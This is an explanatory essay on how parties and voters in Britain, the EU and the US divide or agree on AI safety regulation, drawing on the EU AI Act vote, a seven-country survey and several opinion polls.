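British parties have disagreed less about AI safety than about many other subjects. A Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute. Labour's manifesto also promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The government had not passed such a law by late 2026, so no party had had to vote on one.

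The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The main centre-left, liberal and centre-right groups all supported it. These groups often vote together, so the result is weaker evidence of cross-party agreement than a similar margin would be in the US Congress.

The best comparison of voters' views is in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, where Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They showed people pairs of invented proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This preference was strongest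 in Britain, Germany and the United States.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-wing and right-wing people did not differ significantly in their support for AI regulation or in the kind they preferred. People's views depended much more on how risky they thought AI was. Trust in government was not associated with support for regulation, which may explain why American Democrats still wanted their government to do more after losing so much confidence in it.

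This result is based on people's general ideology, not the party they support, and it combines all seven countries, so a division within one of them might not show. Americans as a whole had no clear preference between national and international rules, and the Fox News poll suggests this was because the parties disagreed. In that poll, most Democrats favoured coordination with other countries and most Republicans opposed it, which left respondents almost evenly split, 51 to 49.

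People with high levels of education, high incomes and professional jobs also put less weight on safety than everyone else did. European integration divides elites from other voters in a similar way, and radical right parties have gained from that division. A European challenger party could use the class difference over AI by accusing mainstream parties of being too friendly to AI companies, although no large party in Britain or Germany has yet built a campaign around this.

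### Which parts of AI regulation are partisan

In Congress, the most partisan part of AI safety regulation is pre-emption of state laws, though both parties have dissenters. Voters divide most by party over how confident they are that the government can regulate AI, but the parties switched sides when the presidency changed hands and could switch again. International coordination may divide the parties for longer, because they already disagree about alliances and treaties on many other subjects. An agreement with China to slow AI development would need support from voters who currently want different things.

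The related disputes over data centres and political bias in AI models are also partisan, but data centres divide politicians much more than voters, and political bias is only indirectly a safety issue because it has little to do with whether models can escape control.

Democrats and Republicans still share several prominent aims. Similar proportions of each want the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers, and most people in both parties want more regulation of some kind. Protecting children is another shared aim. Majorities in both parties also think AI is moving too fast, but only 54 per cent of Republicans do, so a small shift in opinion could leave the two majorities on opposite sides.

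Experts still settle most of the details, such as what a company's safety plan must contain, how to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and which incidents are serious enough to report. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety plans. Laws in California and New York, bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, and international efforts all take this approach. Hardly any voters have an opinion on these details, and no party campaigns on them.

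The public seems content with this arrangement. When Navigator asked people which three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48 per cent chose independent experts from outside government and the industry. A third chose a new federal agency, and 21 per cent chose AI companies. But if Congress creates an agency to run the tests, the president will probably appoint its head, and voters may then judge the tests by their opinion of the president.
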